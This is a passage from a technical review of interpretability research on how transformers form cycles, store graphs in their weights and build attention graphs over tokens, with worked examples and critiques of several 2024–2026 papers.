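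A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so a high $\tau$ establishes a cycle of period two only if successive texts still differ. With a prompt that demanded more varied grammar, a direct paraphrase differed from its source by 0.68, while texts two rounds apart differed by 0.33 on average. Plots of the distances between all rounds also had the alternating pattern that a two-step cycle produces.

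The task helps to explain the alternation. Suppose a model is much more likely to produce two wordings, A and B, than any others. It then rewords A as B and B as A. In one variant, Wang and colleagues also supplied the previous text and required the new text to differ from both the current and previous ones. The period rose to three, as this explanation predicts. They attribute the cycles more generally to reversible tasks, in which the previous text is always an acceptable answer. Polishing a text scored 0.86 and making it more formal scored 0.65. Translating back and forth scored 0.87, but that task makes the text alternate between two languages.

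The cycles were fairly robust. They persisted when the researchers switched at random between four prompts, alternated between four models, or made the choice of words more random. Editing 5% of the text after every round weakened them to different degrees:

| Edit after each round | $\tau$ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 0.73 |
| Inserting or deleting words | 0.66 |
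| Swapping words | 0.62 |

These edits never stop, so the lower scores combine the damage from each new edit with any failure to recover from earlier ones. A single edit followed by several rounds without edits would show more clearly whether the text returns to its old cycle.

### Models that use each layer once

An ordinary transformer runs its stack once, so even if repeating the stack would lead to a fixed point, the model stops long before reaching it. Feeding the final state back into the first layer to look for convergence would create a new system, whose layers would receive inputs unlike those in training. The retrofitted Llama shows that layers from an ordinary model can become part of a convergent loop, but only with input injection and further training. Its fixed points are not evidence that the original Llama had any.

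Looped and ordinary models share some behaviour within a single pass. Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads its attention, then compared the pattern across layers in each pass of a looped model with the pattern across all the layers of an ordinary model. The average correlation was 0.89 for the retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae, 0.47 for Ouro and −0.24 for Huginn. A model can converge without this resemblance, as Huginn does, or have some of it and still drift, as Ouro does. So even if an ordinary model's layers behave like one pass of a convergent loop, that does not show that they pull states towards an attractor.

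We can infer even less about individual layers from the paraphrase cycles. Each round of paraphrasing runs the whole network once per generated token, and choosing the most probable paraphrase discards any difference in the vectors too small to change the choice. A text can therefore settle into a cycle even if many of the layers amplify small disturbances.

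## Can trained weights store a graph?

Small transformers trained on the paths or links of a graph store the graph in their weights and can use it to find new paths. They store it in at least two forms. Some hold a table of separate links, while others arrange the nodes' embeddings so that the distances between them reflect the graph's overall shape. Neither form requires the model's states to settle towards attractors. The clearest evidence comes from artificial graphs, and how much of it applies to large language models is uncertain.

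### Two tables for finding a path

In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to find paths in a directed graph whose nodes are tokens. Each training sequence names a source and a target, then gives a path between them. In "1 3 1 2 3", for example, the source is 1, the target is 3, and the path is 1→2→3. In the test, the model gets only a source and a target and has to write a valid path.

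An ideal solver needs two tables, the adjacency matrix and a reachability matrix that lists which nodes have a route to each target. At each step, it picks a node that has both an edge from the current node and a route to the target. Wang and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer and one head can do this if its embeddings have two more dimensions than the graph has nodes. The feed-forward layer stores the adjacency matrix, and the head's value matrix stores the reachability matrix.

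To analyse what training finds, they simplify the model. All attention goes to the target, every token has its own dimension, and the feed-forward layer is a single matrix $W^M$. If $i$ is the current node and $j$ the target, the probability that the model moves to $k$ is

$$p_{ij}(k)=\frac{\exp(W^M_{ik}+W^V_{jk})}{\sum_\ell\exp(W^M_{i\ell}+W^V_{j\ell})},$$

where $W^V$ is the value matrix. The derivative of the training loss is

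$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial W^M_{ik}}=\sum_jN_{ij}\,p_{ij}(k)-\sum_jN_{ijk}.$$

$N_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ is the current node when the target is $j$, and $N_{ijk}$ is the number of those times that the next node is $k$. So the derivative is the number of moves from $i$ to $k$ that the model predicts, minus the actual number. Suppose training contains ten moves from node 1, seven of them to node 2 and none to node 5. If the model gives node 2 a probability of 0.5 and node 5 a probability of 0.1 each time, the derivatives are $5-7=-2$ and $1-0=1$. Gradient descent then raises the score for node 2 and lowers the score for node 5. The score of an edge that never occurs keeps falling, so the larger entries of $W^M$ come to correspond to the edges seen in training.

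The same argument applies to $W^V$, with the target in place of the current node. But $W^V$ learns that $k$ has a route to $j$ only if some training path to $j$ passes through $k$ after its starting node.

Wang and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers with one to six layers, one to six heads and 120-dimensional embeddings on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes. Accuracy was high on the smallest graphs and fell as the graphs grew. More heads made little difference, and more layers helped slightly at best. In the one-layer models for smaller graphs, almost all attention went to the target, as the theory assumes.

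The adjacency matrix was read from a one-layer model by passing each node's embedding through the feed-forward layer, adding the embedding itself, and converting the sum into next-token scores. With 100 nodes, the large scores matched the edges. With more nodes than dimensions, the score matrix has a rank of at most 120, and the match was less exact, though almost every edge still had a large score. This method treats the feed-forward layer as if it processed the current node and the target separately. The approximation is reasonable here because the layer's output for both together had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 to 0.93 with the sum of its separate outputs.

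The team also tested Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a player rearranges stacks of blocks. The 73 possible arrangements of four blocks served as the graph's nodes. Accuracy approached 100% even with 30-dimensional embeddings, although smaller embeddings took longer to train. Embeddings therefore don't always need as many dimensions as the graph has nodes.

The Blocksworld model's second table also gave low scores to 24 arrangements because no training path passed through them. These appear to be the single towers of four blocks. The only move from a tower is to take off its top block, so a path without repeats can't pass through one. Every arrangement can reach every other, so the low scores are wrong as a record of reachability, but they are useful for choosing the next move.

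### Paths that no training example joined

The limits of the reachability table show up when a new path has to combine several old ones. Suppose the training paths are 1→2→3, 3→4→5 and 1→6, and the model has to go from 1 to 5. If each table contributes 0 or 1, the scores for the first move are:

| Next node | Edge from 1 | Seen on the way to 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
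| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The correct move, to node 2, gets the same score as moves to a dead end and to two nodes that have no edge from node 1. Node 3 gets no score for reachability because it was the source of its path to node 5.

The trained models behaved much as this example suggests. Scores for real but unobserved routes were almost the same as those for pairs with no route. In most cases, accuracy was much lower when no neighbour of the source had appeared on a training path to the target, even in models with six layers and six heads.

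Wang and colleagues attribute this to next-token training. Raising the score of an unobserved node on the way to a target takes probability from the observed next nodes, which increases the training loss. This argument works for the simplified model, where a target's entry in $W^V$ affects the prediction from every current node. A more flexible model could change its predictions for just the combinations that never occur in training, without changing its training loss. The failure of the larger models is therefore an experimental finding that the theorem does not imply.

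Later work suggests that the limit depends on the training data. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2026), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues report that Khona and colleagues got transformers to find new paths in a stored graph of 200 nodes, although those paths partly overlapped with training paths. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that models trained only on paths fail to go beyond familiar ones, and that models do better when they also memorise single edges. But single edges did not help the simplified ALPINE model, whose $W^V$ matrix recorded only observed routes even when the training data included every edge as a path of length one.

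Transformers can also learn to join links when the graph is in the input rather than the weights. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can tell whether two nodes are connected if they are up to $3^L$ links apart, because each layer can triple the distance covered. But an ordinary two-layer model trained on random 20-node graphs failed on almost all graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, even though their longest distance is 9, which is within the two-layer limit of $3^2$. Ye and colleagues trace such failures to a shortcut that counts each node's links. When they trained only on graphs within the $3^L$ limit, both the simplified and the ordinary models learned the exact method.

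### How training writes a graph into attention

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proves that a transformer can learn a graph over positions in its attention weights. In the paper's task, each token depends on at most one earlier token, called its parent. The parents' positions are the same in every sequence, but the probabilities that link a token to its parent change from one sequence to the next. The model therefore has to learn the positions during training and estimate the probabilities from the current sequence.

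The model has two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. After training, each position attends to its parent in the first layer and stores a copy of the parent's token. In the second layer, the last position attends to all positions whose parent's token matches its own and averages the tokens at those positions. If every parent is the previous position, this is an induction head.

The proof follows the gradient of the first layer's attention scores. For position $i$, the score of position $j$ grows according to

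$$g_{ij}=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{s,s'}\frac{\pi(s'\mid s)}{\mu_\pi(s')}\,P(s_j=s,\;s_i=s')\Big]-1,$$

where $\pi(s'\mid s)$ is the probability of token $s'$ given the parent token $s$, and $\mu_\pi$ gives the long-run token frequencies. For the true parent, $g_{ij}$ equals a form of the mutual information between the two tokens, and no other position has a larger value. The reason is the data processing inequality. Any other earlier position is related to $i$ only through the parent, so it can't carry more information about $i$ than the parent does.

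In a language with two symbols, for example, half the sequences might repeat the parent symbol with probability 0.9 and half might switch to the other symbol with probability 0.9. The parent's $g$ is 0.64 in both halves. The grandparent's is 0.51 in the first half and −0.51 in the second, and the token's own is 0.8 and −0.8, so both average 0. If all sequences tended to repeat the parent symbol, the token's own $g$ would be the largest and the first steps of training would favour the wrong position. The theorem avoids this by assuming that the probabilities average out to uniform across sequences.

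It also assumes long sequences, unlimited data, at most one parent per position, and layers trained one after the other. Nichani and colleagues found the same weight pattern in experiments that trained both layers together. When positions had several parents, the model learned to assign a separate head to each parent.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*, derive a different graph, with vocabulary tokens as nodes. They build one token-priority graph for each last token by taking all training sequences that end in it and drawing an edge from each sequence's correct next token to every token in that sequence. Suppose "a b c" continues with "a", and "b c" continues with "b". The edges rank "a" above "b" and "b" above "c". After long training, the last token "c" gives nearly all its attention to "a" if "a" is present, and otherwise to "b".

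If "a b c" also continues with "b" equally often, there are edges in both directions between "a" and "b". They now belong to the same strongly connected component, a group in which every node can reach every other. Attention then splits evenly between them, and "c" still gets almost none. The query-key weights approach the form

$$W\approx C\,W_{\text{hard}}+W_{\text{soft}}.$$

The first part separates the components, and its strength $C$ grows without limit. The second part divides attention within a component and stays finite. $W_{\text{hard}}$ doesn't preserve every edge, since it is the same for three tokens whether their edges form a ring or link every pair.

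This theorem covers one attention layer with an identity value matrix and a fixed output layer that matches the embeddings. The vocabulary can't be larger than the embedding dimension, and the correct next token must already appear in the input. The last assumption is a serious restriction because language models often predict words that the text does not yet contain. *Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* (2025) uses the same graphs and assumptions.

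### Looking up a link or measuring a distance

The ALPINE tables store separate links, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues call associative memory and contrast with geometric memory. If $\Phi(u)$ is the embedding of node $u$, the simplest edge lookup scores a pair of nodes as

$$\Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v),\qquad W=\sum_{(a,b)\in E}\Phi(a)\,\Phi(b)^\top,$$

where $E$ is the set of edges. If the embeddings have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the score is 1 for an edge and 0 otherwise. The embeddings serve only as labels, and all the information about the graph is in $W$. A geometric memory instead uses $\Phi(u)^\top\Phi(v)$, so the positions of the embeddings have to encode the graph.

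Take four nodes in a row, 1–2–3–4. The Laplacian's second eigenvector is proportional to $(0.92,\,0.38,\,-0.38,\,-0.92)$. Using its entries as positions gives the following distances:

| Pair | Steps apart | Edge lookup score | Distance between positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 2–3 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 1–3 | 2 | 0 | 1.31 |
| 1–4 | 3 | 0 | 1.85 |

Edge lookup scores both 1–3 and 1–4 as 0, while the positions show that node 4 is further from node 1 than node 3 is. The adjacency matrix $A$ also contains this information, but extracting it takes repeated lookups. Entry 1–3 first becomes nonzero in $A^2$, and entry 1–4 in $A^3$.

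The positions are less precise about individual edges. Along this direction, the dot product is 0.35 for the pair 1–2 but −0.15 for 2–3, although edges connect both pairs. Using more eigenvectors can correct such errors. But if a model kept every eigenvector of the adjacency matrix at full weight, its scores would reproduce the matrix exactly, and both 1–3 and 1–4 would score 0 again. The scores reflect the graph's wider shape only if the model gives extra weight to the eigenvectors that describe it.

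### A search that edge lookup makes hard

Noroozizadeh and colleagues used path-star graphs to find out which kind of memory a model forms. In these graphs, many separate paths of equal length start from one root. The model memorises the edges of one fixed graph from training examples that have a node as the input and a neighbour as the target. In other examples, the input is the last node of a path, called the leaf, and the target is the whole path from the root. The test uses leaves whose full paths never appeared in training.

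Only the first move from the root is difficult, because each node after it leads to just one next node. To choose the first move with edge lookup, the model would have to trace the path back from the leaf one edge at a time before writing anything. In an earlier version of the task, which gave a new graph in every prompt, models trained to predict the next token failed even on tiny graphs.

The models succeeded when the graph was stored in their weights. The researchers trained a mid-sized GPT-style transformer and Mamba, a sequence model without attention, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, with paths of six to ten steps. Both models predicted the first move on unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy, even when the path-finding examples trained only the first move and covered 75% of the paths. In a graph with n paths, a random guess would be right one time in n.

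The embeddings suggest how the models find the first node on the path to a leaf. The leaf and the first node of a path were closer to each other than to the corresponding nodes of other paths. A model can therefore choose the root's neighbour that best matches the leaf, which replaces up to ten lookups with one comparison. In a control experiment, models with frozen embeddings failed at the task, so the arrangement of the embeddings seems to matter.

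Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue against edge lookup because learning a chain of lookups without feedback on the intermediate steps should take time that grows exponentially with path length. Their argument is not a proof because, as they acknowledge, most of the theorems on this problem concern the hardest function in a class, which may not be the one a model has to learn here.

These models joined edges that no training example had shown as one path, which the ALPINE models struggled to do, but the conditions were more favourable. Training included every edge in both directions, and the backward edges were critical on the large graphs. The models also received pause tokens, which gave them extra computation before they answered. Path-star graphs are also simple, because the first move towards a node depends only on which branch the node is on. The team reports success on some harder tree-shaped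 graphs but says it is unclear how well the method works on other shapes.

### Why would a model arrange the nodes this way?

A lookup table and a geometric arrangement can both fit the training edges. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested four possible reasons for a model to favour the second:

| Possible reason | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Path-finding examples reward the arrangement | It also forms in training on single edges |
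| The model has no room for a lookup table | The same small models can fit the edges by lookup if their embeddings are frozen |
| Training finds a lookup table too slowly | On a tiny graph, lookup forms in 2 steps and the arrangement in about 100 |
| The arrangement is more compact | On sparse graphs such as these, lookup is at most about twice as complex |

In the first result, a model trained on edges alone needed further training only on first moves to do well on unseen paths. The arrangement was therefore already present and useful before the model had seen any path-finding examples.

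Capacity was not a constraint on the large graphs either. The paper cites a theoretical result that a feed-forward layer with embeddings of dimension $m$ can store roughly $m^2$ associations. With $m\approx400$, that is about 160,000, and a path-star graph of 50,000 nodes has about 100,000 edges, counting both directions.

The researchers studied how the arrangement forms in a minimal version of Node2Vec, a method for turning graph nodes into vectors. It uses a single embedding matrix $V$ for both input and output, so it can't hold an ordinary lookup table. On small graphs, its embeddings line up with the Laplacian eigenvectors that describe large-scale shape, like the second eigenvector in the four-node example.

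Earlier theories explained this by a shortage of dimensions, a penalty on large weights, or training on paths of several steps. Here it happened without any of the three. With 100 dimensions, far more than the graph had nodes, the embeddings of a cycle still used only two. Training changes the embeddings according to

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=\eta\,C(t)\,V,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the matrix $C$ changes as the predictions change. The components of $V$ along most eigenvectors shrink, while $C$ comes to map the remaining ones to zero. The product $CV$ then vanishes and learning stops. Noroozizadeh and colleagues support this account with experiments and a partial proof, but have no general theorem about where the process ends.

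The transformers' embeddings resembled those of Node2Vec but were less orderly. The team conjectures that transformers mix the two kinds of memory. Node2Vec excludes the competing lookup table from the start, so it can't be used to explain why geometry prevails in a transformer. The main question in the paper's title therefore remains open, as does which graphs and training settings favour each kind of memory.

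A stored graph may also be hard to recognise from the distances between its nodes. In some models, neighbours lay far apart, while nodes two steps apart in the graph lay close together. The four-node path has an eigenvector with this pattern, proportional to $(0.59,\,-0.95,\,0.95,\,-0.59)$, whose eigenvalue in the adjacency matrix is negative. Including this eigenvector lowers each node's score with itself, which improves predictions when no node has an edge to itself. Adding self-edges to the training data usually removed this pattern.

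### From artificial graphs to language

The graphs in these experiments are easier to learn than relations in ordinary text. Each node is a single token, every edge expresses the same relation, and training presents the edges in a uniform format. In ordinary text, a name may span several tokens, people may be connected by different relations such as kinship or employment, and the same fact can be worded in many ways. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call the extension to natural language highly non-trivial, and they did not test large models or large-scale pretraining.

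In language models, the step from the vector for "cow" to the vector for "calf" resembles the step from "cat" to "kitten". Such patterns are not enough to show that a model stores a graph of facts, because many regularities in text could produce them. Similarly, the statistics that Im and colleagues found in attention weights link words by how they occur together, which need not match the relations between the things the words name. In the path-star task, by contrast, no edge can be inferred from the others, so the model has to memorise each one.

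More direct evidence comes from questions that require a model to combine two stored facts without writing out the intermediate step, such as "What is the calling code of Frida Kahlo's birthplace?" Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe pretrained models' results on such questions as limited or mixed. Models trained on invented facts have succeeded, but only with very large amounts of data, a suitable order of examples, or very long training.

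These failures don't rule out geometric memory. A model trained to recall one item from another often can't do the reverse (the reversal curse), and ordinary text may state a fact in only one direction. The model may also lack enough computation before its first answer token. Success on two-step questions wouldn't establish geometric memory either, because a model could answer them with two lookups in successive layers. Testing longer chains of facts that never occur together would better distinguish the two kinds of memory, especially if researchers also moved the embeddings and checked whether the answers changed accordingly.

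Editing facts is another way to test how a model stores a graph. With edge lookup, a researcher could change one link and leave the others nearly intact. In a geometric memory, moving one node changes its distance to all the others, so one edit should disturb other facts too. Noroozizadeh and colleagues cite work by Nishi and colleagues that found this problem in models trained on cyclic graphs. Similar side effects in a language model would be consistent with geometric storage, but they could also arise because unrelated facts share the same weights.

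## Does a model form a graph over the tokens it is reading?

Attention weights link the tokens of a text into a graph. The model uses its trained weights to compute a new graph for each text, rather than storing one in them. It is less clear whether the edges follow relations in the text, or whether they affect the output as much as their attention weights suggest. Several results that seem to show a meaningful graph have simpler explanations.

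### A rule for making graphs

When attention is treated as message passing, the message from token $j$ to token $i$ is $A_{ij}W_{OV}N(x_j)$. Graph neural networks pass messages only along the edges of a given graph. *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (El, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer as a graph neural network in which every node is linked to every other and the model computes the edge weights itself. A causal mask removes the edges that point to later tokens.

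Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it computes 1,024 graphs for every text, one per head. Replacing one word changes the edges that start at that word and at every later word, but the query-key matrices that produce those edges stay the same.

### What the causal mask fixes in advance

Take a head with these attention weights for a text of three tokens:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.6&0.4&0\\0.5&0.2&0.3\end{pmatrix}.$$

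The matrix is triangular, so its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries 1, 0.4 and 0.3. They only show how much each token attends to itself. If the last row were $(0.1,\,0.6,\,0.3)$, token 3 would attend mostly to token 2 instead of token 1, but the eigenvalues would be the same.

Attention weights can be used as the probabilities of a random walk that moves from each token to one it attends to. From token 3, the walk is at token 1 with probability 0.5 after one step and 0.77 after two. It can never move to a later token or leave token 1, so it always ends there. The same is true of any text, because a softmax gives every permitted edge a positive weight. A centrality score based on where the walk ends therefore goes entirely to token 1, whatever the words mean.

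Adding up the attention each token receives also favours early tokens. If every token in a 100-token text spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, the first token receives a total of 5.19 and the last receives 0.01. A high score is informative only if it exceeds what the causal mask alone would produce.

Attention sinks add to this effect, because the first token is a sink in many language models. Sinks probably form because softmax weights have to sum to 1. A head with nothing useful to copy can't set all its attention weights to zero, but it can attend to a token whose vector $W_{OV}$ maps to nearly zero. The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it. The largest hub in an attention graph may therefore be a token that heads attend to when they have nothing useful to copy.

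### Why a large weight can have little effect

Suppose a head gives two tokens the weights 0.9 and 0.1, and $W_{OV}$ turns their vectors into $(0.1,\,0)$ and $(0,\,5)$. The messages are $(0.09,\,0)$ and $(0,\,0.5)$, so the edge with the smaller weight carries a message more than five times as long. One correction is to measure each edge by the length of its message, which gives a low score to attention sinks whose messages are near zero. But long messages can still cancel each other out, and they may have no effect on later layers.

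Another approach is to ask how the head's output $o_i$ would respond to a small change in an attention score:

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial s_{ij}}=A_{ij}\big(W_{OV}N(x_j)-o_i\big).$$

The response is zero if all the attended tokens supply the same vector, because it then makes no difference which of them the head attends to. It is also close to zero if one token has nearly all the weight, even though removing that token's edge could change the output greatly.

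Another problem is that, from the second layer on, a token's vector already contains information from other tokens. To follow these indirect links, El and colleagues average the attention matrices of all heads in a layer and multiply the averages of successive layers. If two layers both had the matrix $A$ above, the last row of the product would be $(0.77,\,0.14,\,0.09)$. This product leaves out the skip connection, which carries token 3's own vector past the attention layer. A common correction averages each attention matrix with the identity before multiplying, which changes the row to $(0.44,\,0.14,\,0.42)$. The correction assumes that the stream and the attention output contribute equally, which need not be true.

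None of these measures replaces an experiment that removes an edge and recalculates the output. Even then, a small change in the output doesn't prove that the edge is unused, because another head may supply the same information.

### Can a graph's spectrum reveal a valid proof?

Noël (2026), in *Geometry of Reason*, claims that valid mathematical reasoning leaves a measurable trace in attention graphs. For each layer, he makes every head's matrix symmetric by averaging it with its transpose, then averages over the heads and calculates the Laplacian $L$. Making the matrix symmetric discards the direction of attention, but the eigenvalues now depend on the links between tokens. The main measures, with $X$ as the matrix of token vectors, are:

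| Measure | Definition | Valid proofs, according to Noël |
|---|---|---|
| Fiedler value | Second-smallest eigenvalue of $L$ | Higher |
| High-frequency energy ratio (HFER) | Share of the squared length of $X$ in the half of the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues | Lower |
| Spectral entropy | How evenly the squared length is spread over all eigenvectors | Higher |
| Smoothness | $1-\operatorname{Tr}(X^\top LX)/(\lambda_{\max}\lVert X\rVert^2)$ | Higher |

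Noël interprets a high Fiedler value as a sign of efficient information flow. But the causal mask also affects this number. No other token attends to the last one, so after the averaging, its links to the rest have a total weight of at most 1/2. For $N$ tokens, this limits the Fiedler value to $N/(2(N-1))$, which is barely above 0.5 for a long text. Three simple patterns in a 100-token text give:

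| Each token attends to | Fiedler value |
|---|---|
| Itself and all earlier tokens equally | 0.5 |
| Only the first token | 0.5 |
| Only the previous token | 0.0005 |

The second pattern is a perfect attention sink, in which later tokens receive nothing from one another. It still scores as high as even attention, so the score does not distinguish it from a well-connected graph.

Noël tested seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 454 proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The best measure for each model separated valid from invalid proofs by 2.09 to 3.30 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$). A single threshold classified 85.9% to 95.6% of the proofs correctly. When he chose the measure, layer and threshold on separate data, accuracy was 82.8% to 85.9%. Always answering "invalid" would be right about 57% of the time.

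The effects are large, but people wrote all 154 of the original valid proofs and models wrote all 300 invalid ones, so the measures may detect who wrote a proof rather than whether it is valid. All seven models read the same proofs, so their agreement doesn't rule this out.

Noël also relabelled rejected proofs as valid when his method classified them as valid, arguing that Lean can reject sound proofs for technical reasons such as a timeout. This moved 33 to 51 proofs per model into the valid group. In a manual audit of 51 such proofs, 37.3% were valid apart from minor problems and 27.5% had failed because of missing imports or similar faults, but 13.7% were incomplete proofs in which the model wrote that it had failed. Changing labels only where they disagree with a classifier raises its measured accuracy, even if some of the new labels are wrong.

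Two controls test for the effect of authorship. The first compared 16 relabelled model-written proofs with 16 faulty ones and found a difference of 1.30 standard deviations in the last layer's Fiedler value, but no significant difference in the other measures. However, the spectral method had selected the relabelled proofs. In the second, stronger control, Noël deleted steps from human proofs or inserted wrong lemmas, which raised the last layer's HFER in Llama 3.2 1B from 0.331 to 0.378. The model-written invalid proofs averaged 0.450, so the edits reproduced about 40% of the original gap. Deleting steps also changes a proof's length, and Noël did not compare these edits with ones that left the proofs valid.

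In Llama 3.1 8B, HFER already separates the two groups by 2.88 standard deviations in the first layer, close to the best value of 3.00. That layer's attention acts directly on the token embeddings, so differences in wording, format or length may be enough to produce this separation. Noël found similar accuracy for short and long proofs, but this doesn't rule out length. If most short proofs were valid and most long ones invalid, a rule based on length alone would also do well on both.

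Some of the reported numbers don't fit the definitions. Smoothness must lie between 0 and 1, but group averages range from −0.144 to 1.012, and some of the impossible values come from the layers with the largest effects. The valid proofs have an average Fiedler value of 0.536 in the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, which is possible only if some of them have 14 tokens or fewer. If none are that short, the Fiedler value wasn't calculated as defined either.

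A test on proof search avoids the problem of authorship because Llama 3.1 8B generated all the proofs, 16 for each problem. Selecting one proof per problem by HFER gave a correct proof for 34.2% of the problems, compared with 29.8% when selecting by the model's own probabilities and 22.4% when selecting at random. HFER therefore seems to contain some information about the quality of a proof, though the test doesn't show that this information comes from logical structure. For informal maths solutions, the separation in Llama 3.2 1B fell to 0.78 standard deviations.

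### Trees of similar tokens

One can also build a graph from the token vectors instead of the attention weights. Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026), in *StructLens*, define the similarity of two tokens in a layer as

$$\frac{1}{1+\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert}$$

and calculate a maximum spanning tree, which joins all tokens with the greatest possible total similarity. They require links to follow the order of the text, so the result is simple: each token is attached to the most similar earlier token. For example, if four tokens have the one-dimensional vectors 0, 5, 1 and 6, the second and third are attached to the first, and the fourth to the second. The second token is far from the first but has no other choice. The method produces a tree even for random vectors, so the tree's existence says nothing about the model.

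To find out whether the trees follow the order of the text, Sakajo and colleagues measured what share of connected groups of four tokens were consecutive in the text. The share is 1 if each token is attached to the previous one, and 1/20 if all the other tokens in a seven-token text are attached to the first. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the share rose towards the middle layers and then fell. Shuffling the input lowered it, so the pattern depends on word order as well as position. In OLMo 2 7B, small groups of neighbouring tokens appeared earlier in training than large ones.

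The trees describe how the model arranges its vectors, but the model doesn't use them as a graph. Attention heads that copy information from the previous token could produce much of this local similarity even if the model doesn't represent phrases.

### Do graph transformers recover a known graph?

Ordinary text has no agreed graph to compare with the attention weights. Graph transformers make the comparison possible because their tokens are the nodes of a known graph. El and colleagues trained small ones with one or two layers to classify nodes in seven datasets, such as networks of scientific papers linked by citations. They combined the attention matrices and kept only the largest entries, about as many as the graph had edges. They then compared these entries with the true edges using the F1 score, which combines the share of kept entries that are real edges with the share of real edges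 that were kept.

| Type of attention | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.07–3.69% |
| Biased towards nodes that are close in the graph | 28–86% |

Choosing the same number of edges at random would score about 0.1% to 1%, depending on the dataset, so unrestricted attention was often no better than chance. These models received information about each node, such as the words in a paper, but not the edges. They didn't rediscover the citations from the words, but that doesn't show that attention would ignore a graph it had been given. The biased models already had information about the edges, because their attention scores included a bonus of 1 divided by the number of steps between two nodes. If all other scores were equal, keeping the largest weights would recover the edges without any learning.

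Restricting attention to the true edges helps on some tasks but not others. A model with one layer and one head classified 85% of the papers in the Cora dataset correctly when attention was restricted to neighbours, compared with 69% when it was unrestricted. On web pages from Cornell University, where linked pages usually belong to different categories, unrestricted attention did slightly better, with 69% correct compared with 64%.

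The unrestricted models also developed "reference nodes", which received a lot of attention from all the other nodes. They resemble attention sinks, but these models had no causal mask, so a mask can't be the only cause of such hubs. El and colleagues suggest that the models classify nodes by comparing them with these references. Testing this would require removing the messages from the reference nodes and checking whether accuracy falls.

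Deberaldini Netto, Eliasof and Ruiz (2026) ask in *Attention Graphons* whether a trained head makes similar graphs from inputs of different sizes. A graphon is a function $W(x,y)$ that gives the weight of the edge between nodes of types $x$ and $y$, so it can generate a graph of any size. For example, if $W(x,y)=xy$, the edge between nodes of types 0.5 and 0.8 has weight 0.4. They use symmetrised pre-softmax scores because the post-softmax weights shrink towards zero as the number of nodes grows.

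On seven of eight real datasets, the graphs varied no more than one would expect if they came from a single graphon. The exception was a dataset of Reddit discussions, at its two largest sizes. Passing this test is weak evidence, since nearly uniform attention would pass too. In experiments with artificial graphs, the researchers replaced the attention scores in large graphs with values from a graphon estimated on smaller ones. Accuracy fell less when the graphs used for the estimate were larger. This supports the view that trained weights can hold a reusable rule for making graphs, although the rule need not reproduce the input graph.

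### Random walks on a grid of words

A prompt can also describe a graph indirectly. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", on a 4 × 4 grid and gave Llama 3.1 8B a random walk over it, so each word in the prompt was a neighbour of the one before. The model had to continue with another neighbour. They averaged each word's vectors over the most recent 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With enough context, the plot resembled the grid, and when the words were arranged in a ring instead, the plot showed a ring.

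To measure the match, they used the Dirichlet energy,

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2,$$

where $A$ is now the adjacency matrix of the grid and $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first reorganises its vectors to match the graph, which then allows it to predict valid moves.

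*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, an induction head can predict "bird" the next time "apple" appears, and the move is always valid. Such a head relies on previous-token heads, which copy information from each token to the next. The researchers ranked all 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B by how strongly they behaved in these two ways, then set the output of the top-ranked heads to zero:

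| Heads removed | Accuracy after a long walk | Grid visible in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.90 | Yes |
| 32 random heads | About 0.85 | Not reported |
| 32 induction heads | About 0.40 | Yes |
| 32 previous-token heads | About 0.30 | No |

Removing the induction heads cut accuracy by more than half, but the grid remained, so the arrangement of the vectors is not enough for the task. Accuracy stayed above the level expected from guessing among the 16 words, about 0.20, so the model kept some ability without these heads.

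The previous-token heads can also explain the grid. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so each word's average vector becomes a mixture of its own vector and those of its neighbours. Take four words in a row, 1–2–3–4, with perpendicular vectors of length 1, and add to each word the average of its neighbours' vectors:

| Pair | Steps apart | Distance before | Distance after |
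|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 2–3 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 1–3 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.58 |
| 1–4 | 3 | 1.41 | 2.00 |

One round of mixing puts the distances in the right order, and the sum of squared distances along the edges falls from 6 to 2. The researchers applied the same mixing to 16 random vectors of 4,096 dimensions and recovered the grid. In Llama itself, the vectors for "math" after "plane" tended to lie between the averages for the two words, as mixing predicts.

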